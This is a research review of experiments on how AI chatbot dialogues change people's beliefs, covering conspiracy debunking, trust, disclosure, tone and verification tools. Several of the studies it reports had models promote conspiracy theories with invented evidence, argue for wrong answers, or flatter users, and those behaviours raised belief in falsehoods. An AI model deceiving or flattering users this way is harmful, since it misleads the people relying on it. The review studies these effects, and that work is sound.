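In 2026 the journal *Science* alerted readers to problems with the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still shows a fall in conspiracy belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political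 scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults on why the dialogues work. The first had 1,290 participants, who began about 82% confident in their theory. One group had the standard dialogue, this time with GPT-4, and each other group had a version with one feature changed.

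| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) | Went from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

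Two more groups were included to test whether the way of measuring belief had created the effect. In one, the sentence that people rated left out their own evidence. Belief still fell by 13.3 and 10.3 points in these groups, so the measurement did not create the effect.

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

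Some of the 3.8-point fall would probably have happened anyway, because belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment after a chat about an unrelated topic. If the same fall occurred in the first experiment, the standard dialogue itself lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the version without facts by about 2.4, a quarter as much.

This result is evidence against simple deference to the AI, because people who believed whatever it said would have changed their minds once it called the theory false, and few did. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found something similar among 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced belief more than simply stating that the claim was incorrect.

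But the version without facts also differed in other ways. Its appeals to feeling may have irritated people, which would make facts look more important than they are. The AI also had to avoid all reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of facts from that of logic. Logic may matter more when facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump soon after it happened. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs, and an analysis of their language linked this to encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as to factual rebuttals.

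In *Just the Facts*, belief fell more when the AI used more facts and rebuttals, and also when it named more sources and experts. Friendliness and common ground made no difference. The researchers did not randomly assign these features of the conversations, and naming an expert body both supplies evidence and appeals to the user's trust in that body. The link with sources therefore doesn't clearly show that facts, rather than trust, changed people's minds.

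Short replies worked no worse than standard ones. The short replies had half as many words but kept two-thirds of the factual claims. Length seems to have mattered less here than in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because people were defending views and reasons they already had.

The first experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. The groups with a changed feature had about 130 to 160 people each, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the standard dialogue. Because the researchers changed only one feature at a time, they also could not tell whether two features can substitute for each other.

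### One message or a whole conversation

The second experiment tested the effect of the conversation itself, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and 11.8 points after a single message from the AI, compared with 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The single message therefore had about four-fifths of the dialogue's effect.

That message was still personal, because the AI wrote it after reading the participant's theory and reasons. The only difference was that the single-message group couldn't respond and didn't get the AI's two further replies.

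The full dialogue probably helps a little more than one message. Adjusted for people's starting beliefs, its advantage was 2.8 points, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to 5.7. The researchers estimated a 97% probability that the dialogue has some advantage and a 7% probability that the advantage exceeds 5 points. More people quit during the dialogue (5.1%) than during the single message (0.8%). Counting everyone who quit as unchanged reduces the advantage to 2.2 points.

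When a correction is accurate, being able to ask follow-up questions seems to matter less than getting a first answer that addresses the reader's own reasons. But the AI can address those reasons only if the reader has stated them. Participants had explained their theory at length before the AI replied, whereas someone who types "@grok is this true?" has given no reasons. Follow-up questions may help that person more, because they show the chatbot what the person finds convincing.

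The dialogue's small advantage may not come from people raising their own questions and objections, because participants in the dialogue also read two more replies full of facts. A fair test would show another group three replies written for someone with the same theory and similar reasons, without letting participants write back. None of the experiments on these dialogues made that comparison.

Other studies also suggest that conversation adds little in the long run. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, had 375 people either discuss a psychology myth (such as that people use only 10% of their brain) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or chat with the AI about something else. The dialogue reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and ten days later, but by two months the two were equally effective.

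The textbook passage was the same for everyone who held a given myth, so the dialogue's early advantage may have come from tailoring rather than conversation. Both AI chats, including the unrelated one, left people more engaged and confident than the passage did, so those feelings were a poor sign of how much someone had learned.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared live chats with written paragraphs more directly. Its 200 participants answered policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether Israel should tax fatty foods. People changed 19% of their answers after chatting with an AI and 18% after reading paragraphs it had written. When the chat partner or writer was human, the figures were 24% and 21%. None of the differences was significant, but each group had only 50 people. Also, nobody answered the questions twice without a chat or a paragraph in between, so some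 answers may have changed anyway.

### Knowing what the AI wants

Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the AI would try to change their mind, compared with 10.9 points in the standard dialogue. The difference was not significant, but this is the least certain result in the first experiment. The data are compatible with disclosure removing none of the effect or slightly more than half of it.

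The disclosure was also mild. Costello and colleagues describe this version as removing the AI's apparent neutrality, but everyone in the experiment read in the instructions that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", including the people who had just learned that it would argue against their belief.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that blunter warnings of political bias lowered ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness and also weakened its effect on beliefs. Their 2,144 participants each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

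Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning. That warning reduced the effect by 28% but left most of it intact. People who saw it wrote more and argued harder, and they reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots afterwards. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so the difference is good evidence that people's view of the source affects how much its arguments persuade them.

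The two experiments are compatible, because a loss of 28% would have been about 3 points in *Just the Facts*, too small for its first experiment to detect reliably. The messages also differed, and an AI trying to persuade someone may still argue more honestly than a biased one.

### The same adviser labelled human or AI

If people change their minds because they see machines as impartial, the same arguments should be less persuasive when people think they come from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o argued with all of them, but some thought they were talking to an AI and others thought it was an "expert".

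Whether the partner was labeled an AI or an "expert" made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the other beliefs fell by about 5. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. However, an "expert" is both human and knowledgeable, so this does not show that people would respond equally to an AI and an ordinary person.

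Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find that belief fell more when the chatbot was presented as human. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them about pandemic conspiracy theories, either labelled as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with a human one, and rose slightly after an unrelated chat. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

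The size of this difference is doubtful. The researchers excluded about a third of the human-label group, 87 people who suspected that their partner was not human. If those people's beliefs had not changed, including them would reduce the group's average fall to about 8.8 points, less than 2 points more than in the AI-label group. If their beliefs had fallen as much as those in the AI-label group, the gap would be about 4 points.

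Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health questions, or may have become warier of it in general since Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment. Neither study found that people changed their minds more because they thought they were talking to a machine, so a favourable machine heuristic evidently does not explain why these dialogues work.

### How much prior trust in AI matters

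General trust in AI still predicted who changed their mind. In three of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7 before the dialogue. The researchers combined data from 2,594 people and measured how much more belief fell after the dialogue than after an unrelated chat.

The dialogue lowered belief by 14.1 points among people with average trust, and each extra point of trust added 2.1 points to the effect (uncertainty range 1.1 to 3.2). Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust (about 2.7 on the scale), and it fell by 17.4 points among people with high trust (about 5.9).

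The paper concludes that trust may help modestly but is unnecessary. That is fair for most people, but the difference between those at the two extremes of trust could be large. If the linear relationship holds across the whole trust scale, someone who strongly distrusts AI would change their belief by about 7 points, and someone who strongly trusts it by about 20.

The experiments did not change anyone's general trust in AI, so something related to trust may explain the pattern. In one of the 2024 experiments, people who were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their beliefs more. The difference between typical low and high scorers was about as large as it was for trust. But the researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the dialogue, when people who had changed their minds may have come to see themselves as more open-minded.

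A similar finding by Ballot and colleagues also has a timing problem. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those with more favourable views of machines changed their beliefs more, but they reported those views after the conversation. They may have liked the AI because it had convinced them.

### Being persuaded by an explanation and trusting its author

Someone can abandon a theory because they trust the AI's judgment that it is false, or because the AI's reasons persuade them. The weak effect of the version without facts suggests that few people changed their minds through trust alone. However, being persuaded by the AI's reasons can also require trust.

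How much a reader has to trust the AI depends on the fact it cites. People who think the Moon landing was staged often point out that the flag seems to wave where there is no air. In one conversation from *Just the Facts*, the AI explained that a horizontal rod along the top held the flag out. Anyone can look for the rod in a photograph. In another, the AI cited a US standards agency, NIST, for the claim that steel had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. A reader who doesn't look this up has to trust that the AI is reporting NIST's findings correctly.

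An invented example shows how trust can matter even when the facts do the persuading. Two readers are each 80% sure of a theory and hear a fact that, if true, would lower their confidence to 40%. If it is false, their confidence stays at 80%. The first reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI has the fact right, and the second thinks there is a 40% chance. Their new levels of confidence should be

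0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 and 0.40 × 40 + 0.60 × 80 = 64.

The same argument moves the more trusting reader 30 points and the other 16. The real results follow this pattern. People with low trust moved less, but they did move, and a warning about bias weakened the effect without removing it.

Participants' own accounts are also consistent with this. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. The question may have encouraged this by asking what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments. Those whose belief had not fallen complained of thin evidence but also of bias, so participants noticed the source mainly when they distrusted it.

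Trust ratings taken after a correction are hard to interpret. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), people's ratings of an automated fact-checker's reliability after a correction depended on their prior beliefs, especially if the researchers had described the system as not very accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people reported more trust in AI after a dialogue in which it argued for a conspiracy theory than after one in which it argued against it.

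Persuading someone with good reasons also doesn't necessarily make them a better judge of the next claim. The 2024 dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed. Two months after the conversations about the attempt on Trump's life, participants were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt. Yet *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports no lasting gain in discernment. These results are compatible, because someone who becomes more sceptical of every surprising claim will reject more false ones without getting better at recognising true ones.

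## Conversations with a chatbot that is wrong

In the 2024 conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs, nearly all of the AI's claims were true. Costello and colleagues tested the opposite case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75 took part, so belief could rise about as far as it could fall.

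### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

The first three studies used GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every study except the third, where its instructions required accurate arguments. The table gives the average change in belief.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
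| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant began 49% confident that "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior". GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

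Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard the case against it moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Lying did not reduce people's trust in the AI. In the first study, general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 points after it refuted one. The difference was small, and in the second study it narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it and said they contained more new information. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with what they already suspected.

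The claim that people trust a misleading AI more is still uncertain. In one sentence on all four studies combined, the paper reports slightly higher trust and better ratings for the AI that refuted the theory, without explaining the conflict with the earlier results.

People were more careful about what they would post. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI refuted a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted one, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

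### What an accuracy instruction, a refusal and a correction changed

Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting theories by about two-thirds but barely changed its success at refuting them. This was partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

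When GPT-4o did follow the instruction to promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's. Only 5.9% of its supporting claims were clearly false, down from 22.8%. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a reader who checked each statement separately might find nothing wrong.

In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 mostly did not promote conspiracy theories, although it had the same instructions as the other three models. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently, but the result shows that a company can build this protection into a capable model.

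Participants who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI had probably given them false information, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails dropped to 10%.

This correction had advantages that are rare in ordinary use. It came immediately, it opened with a warning that the first AI had misled the user, and the second AI had the full transcript and the first one's instructions. Nobody measured how well a correction would work if it came a week later, or from a source that knew nothing about the original conversation.

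### Wrong explanations without a conversation

An AI can mislead people without having a conversation with them. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 1,192 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true each statement was, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and another also read a sentence or two of reasons written by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

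Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones, and the effect was larger when the verdicts came with reasons. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The AI called it true on the grounds that the organisation was launching a bus tour with stops in several cities.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. This may be partly because the deceptive explanations had more room to change people's ratings. That problem doesn't affect the comparison of wrong verdicts with and without reasons, because both push ratings in the same direction.

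One of the paper's trivia examples also has its labels reversed. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange, so that searchers can find it, as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. This one item could not produce the overall result, and it does not affect the headlines.

Neither people's trust in AI nor their tendency to think carefully, measured with a short reasoning test, reliably changed how much the deceptive explanations swayed them. The logic of the explanation mattered more. People were less persuaded by reasons that would not support the verdict even if true. The bus tour is one such reason, because Planned Parenthood could run one without ever announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". Readers can notice this kind of gap without looking anything up, which they can't do with an invented fact.

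### Advisers with good and bad records

Danry and colleagues gave people one fixed message per statement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues studied whether people learn over several conversations that an AI is unreliable. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, but not misinformation.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and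 allowed to lie.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if all four of its earlier answers had been right, compared with 80% if two had been right and 61% if none had. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without learning the correct answers. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to whether students followed the fifth.

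The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It made persuasion harder by using as the fifth question the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always gave a wrong answer to that question, whatever its earlier record. Some participants had no conversation and saw only the hint "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

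| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of people switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference in either case.

When the advice was wrong, 67% of the people with a reliable adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% of those with an unreliable adviser. The difference shows that people had learned which adviser was reliable, but in these cases their trust led more of them to a wrong answer.

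Feedback did not reduce over-reliance on this last question overall. Averaged across people whose adviser had been good and people whose adviser had been bad, about 44% switched to the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback made people less likely to switch if their adviser had been bad, but more likely if it had been good.

That is still a sensible way to respond to a track record. An adviser that has been right four times out of four will usually be right the fifth time, and the experiment was designed to break this pattern. But people who use a good chatbot also meet most of its mistakes after a long run of correct answers.

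### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which included feedback and 263 decision-makers recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. People accepted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65%. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of those who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it proved reliable.

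The researchers' conclusion that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained is slightly too strong. GPT-5's success rose from 74% on the first question to 90% after it had been right every time, in a comparison that allows for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth. But that increase was only just significant, and it was not significant in another version of the comparison.

A good record helped GPT-5 much more than human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right before and 55% when it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Many human advisers did not know the subject well. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A bad explanation may have cancelled the benefit of having been right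 before.

People who noticed an adviser's errors could not tell why it made them. In the first experiment, they thought the always-wrong adviser was about as likely to be mistaken as to be following instructions to mislead them. The cause affects how far people should trust a chatbot on other subjects, since a mistaken one may be reliable there, while one instructed to mislead may be wrong about anything.

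These findings come from puzzles in which participants had no political or personal stake, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. People would probably defend a belief about an election more stubbornly than one about helium balloons. The advisers were also trying to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually unintended.

### Why follow-up questions are a poor test

A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer can easily ask it to explain or defend itself, and there is some evidence that this helps. In the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions switched to its answer after a conversation 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With only a hint, they switched 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive in both cases,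 but much more so when it was right.

This advantage for the truth depended on how sure people were of their own answers. In the combined data from all four experiments, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong among people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive among people who were 50% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

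Resisting false answers did not make people warier, either. Among people who got no feedback, those who had resisted in the first four conversations were just as likely to accept a false answer in the fifth.

A chatbot will sometimes admit that a false answer is wrong when a user questions it. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to find the day it reaches half its day-ten size. GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue for day five instead of the correct answer, day nine, and in 54% of those conversations it admitted that day five was wrong. Anyone can check this answer by counting back one day from day ten. Readers can't use arithmetic to check a false claim about what a document says or where someone filmed a video, and the AI can support that claim with another false one. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations.

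The AI seldom backed down on other questions. It conceded in 8% of the conversations where it was defending a wrong answer and in only one of 1,467 where it was defending a right one. A concession was therefore a very good sign that the AI had been wrong, but a refusal to concede meant little. Suppose a chatbot is right about 80% of true-or-false claims and concedes at these rates. If it stands by its answer, the chance that the answer is right becomes

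0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.92) = 0.81.

The reader has asked the chatbot to reconsider and learned almost nothing. If the same reader consults a separate source that is also right 80% of the time, and it agrees, the chance becomes

(0.80 × 0.80) ÷ (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.94.

The second calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently, but when a chatbot answers a question about its own previous answer, the mistakes in the two answers are far from independent.

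The concession rates come from an AI instructed to maintain its position, so an ordinary chatbot may behave differently. Concessions would also be uninformative if a chatbot gave way whenever a user objected, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. GPT-5 had the opposite problem and never conceded in 702 conversations.

Asking the chatbot more questions gave people little protection. Longer conversations were slightly less persuasive in the second experiment, but length had no clear effect in the third or fourth. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

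People were also more likely to give in when the AI flattered them. This pattern held when the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and accounted for what the participant had just written. But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### A friendly tone

Randomised experiments suggest that a chatbot's tone affects belief. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. The chatbot had a neutral version and a warm version. The warm one used the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

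The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, and its effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones in the statistical model). The researchers emphasise the effect for wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant, but the other narrowly missed significance. Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than making its mistakes especially hard to spot. It had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

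In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's tone affects how credible people find false health information. They told 477 participants that the study was a trial of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received misinformation, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant's style was highly conversational. Since each participant sent only one question, the result is more about conversational style than about back-and-forth conversation.

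The reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. According to the journal abstract, the effect arose because the conversational style made people's belief that machines lack human judgement less active. In an earlier conference abstract about what appears to be the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead wrote that the style made people feel they were dealing with a social being. Both could be true, but the change suggests the data do not clearly favour one explanation.

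### Does a verification button help?

Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which one group had to press before continuing and the other could skip. The fourth group had no way to verify the answer.

According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. When pressing was optional, nearly half did so.

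In the optional group, this pattern could appear even if pressing the button had no effect on trust. Suppose half of the group already doubts the answer and rates it 3 out of 7, while the other half believes it and rates it 5. If only the doubters press the button, people who pressed it will report less trust than people who did not.

The required check can solve the self-selection problem because everyone in that group pressed the button, whether they had doubts or not. Researchers would need to compare the whole group with everyone who had no way to verify the answer. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference in average trust would be an effect of the check. Comparing everyone who pressed a button, required or optional, with everyone who did not would bring self-selection back.

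Neither the journal abstract nor McVerry's account gives a separate result for the group required to verify. Both attribute the drop in trust to using the verification option, which is consistent with the check lowering trust but does not establish that it did. The study split 477 people across eight combinations of tone and verification, or about 60 per combination, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

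Even a clean result from the required group would not show whether the button helped people tell false answers from true ones, because the assistant gave everyone misinformation. A button that made people doubt every answer would have scored as well as one that exposed only false answers.

Requiring a check also does not ensure that people read the result. On a phone, they might learn to press the button as automatically as they accept a website's cookies.

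### Feedback from outside the conversation

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people could check the chatbot's answers however they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. How often they checked did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

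The more often people consulted other AI tools, the more correct answers they gave overall. Visiting more ordinary web pages showed no such benefit. But the benefit of other AI tools was significant only when the first chatbot was right, so they seem to have helped people confirm right answers more than fix wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that chatbots and search engines tend to get wrong, so a second AI could easily repeat the first one's mistake. Searching the web was not much safer, because the wrong options came from common but misleading search results.

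An outside source is most useful when it has information the chatbot did not use, such as the original document, a witness or an expert's own measurements. The feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments was ideal in this respect, since it came from the researchers' answer key, arrived immediately and left no room for argument. It corrected the answer people had just given, and people also learned from it how far to trust the adviser's next answer.

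Practice with an AI does not seem to replace such feedback. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real, then discussed their judgements with an AI. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average while they had its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The sample was small and fatigue could also have lowered scores, but there was no sign that the conversations had taught people to judge news for themselves.

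Readers can seldom look up whether a chatbot was right about a rumour. Evidence may take days to appear, and by then they may have forgotten which chatbot said what. On X, a Community Note could give readers an outside check on Grok's verdict, but few of the posts that people ask Grok to check ever display one.
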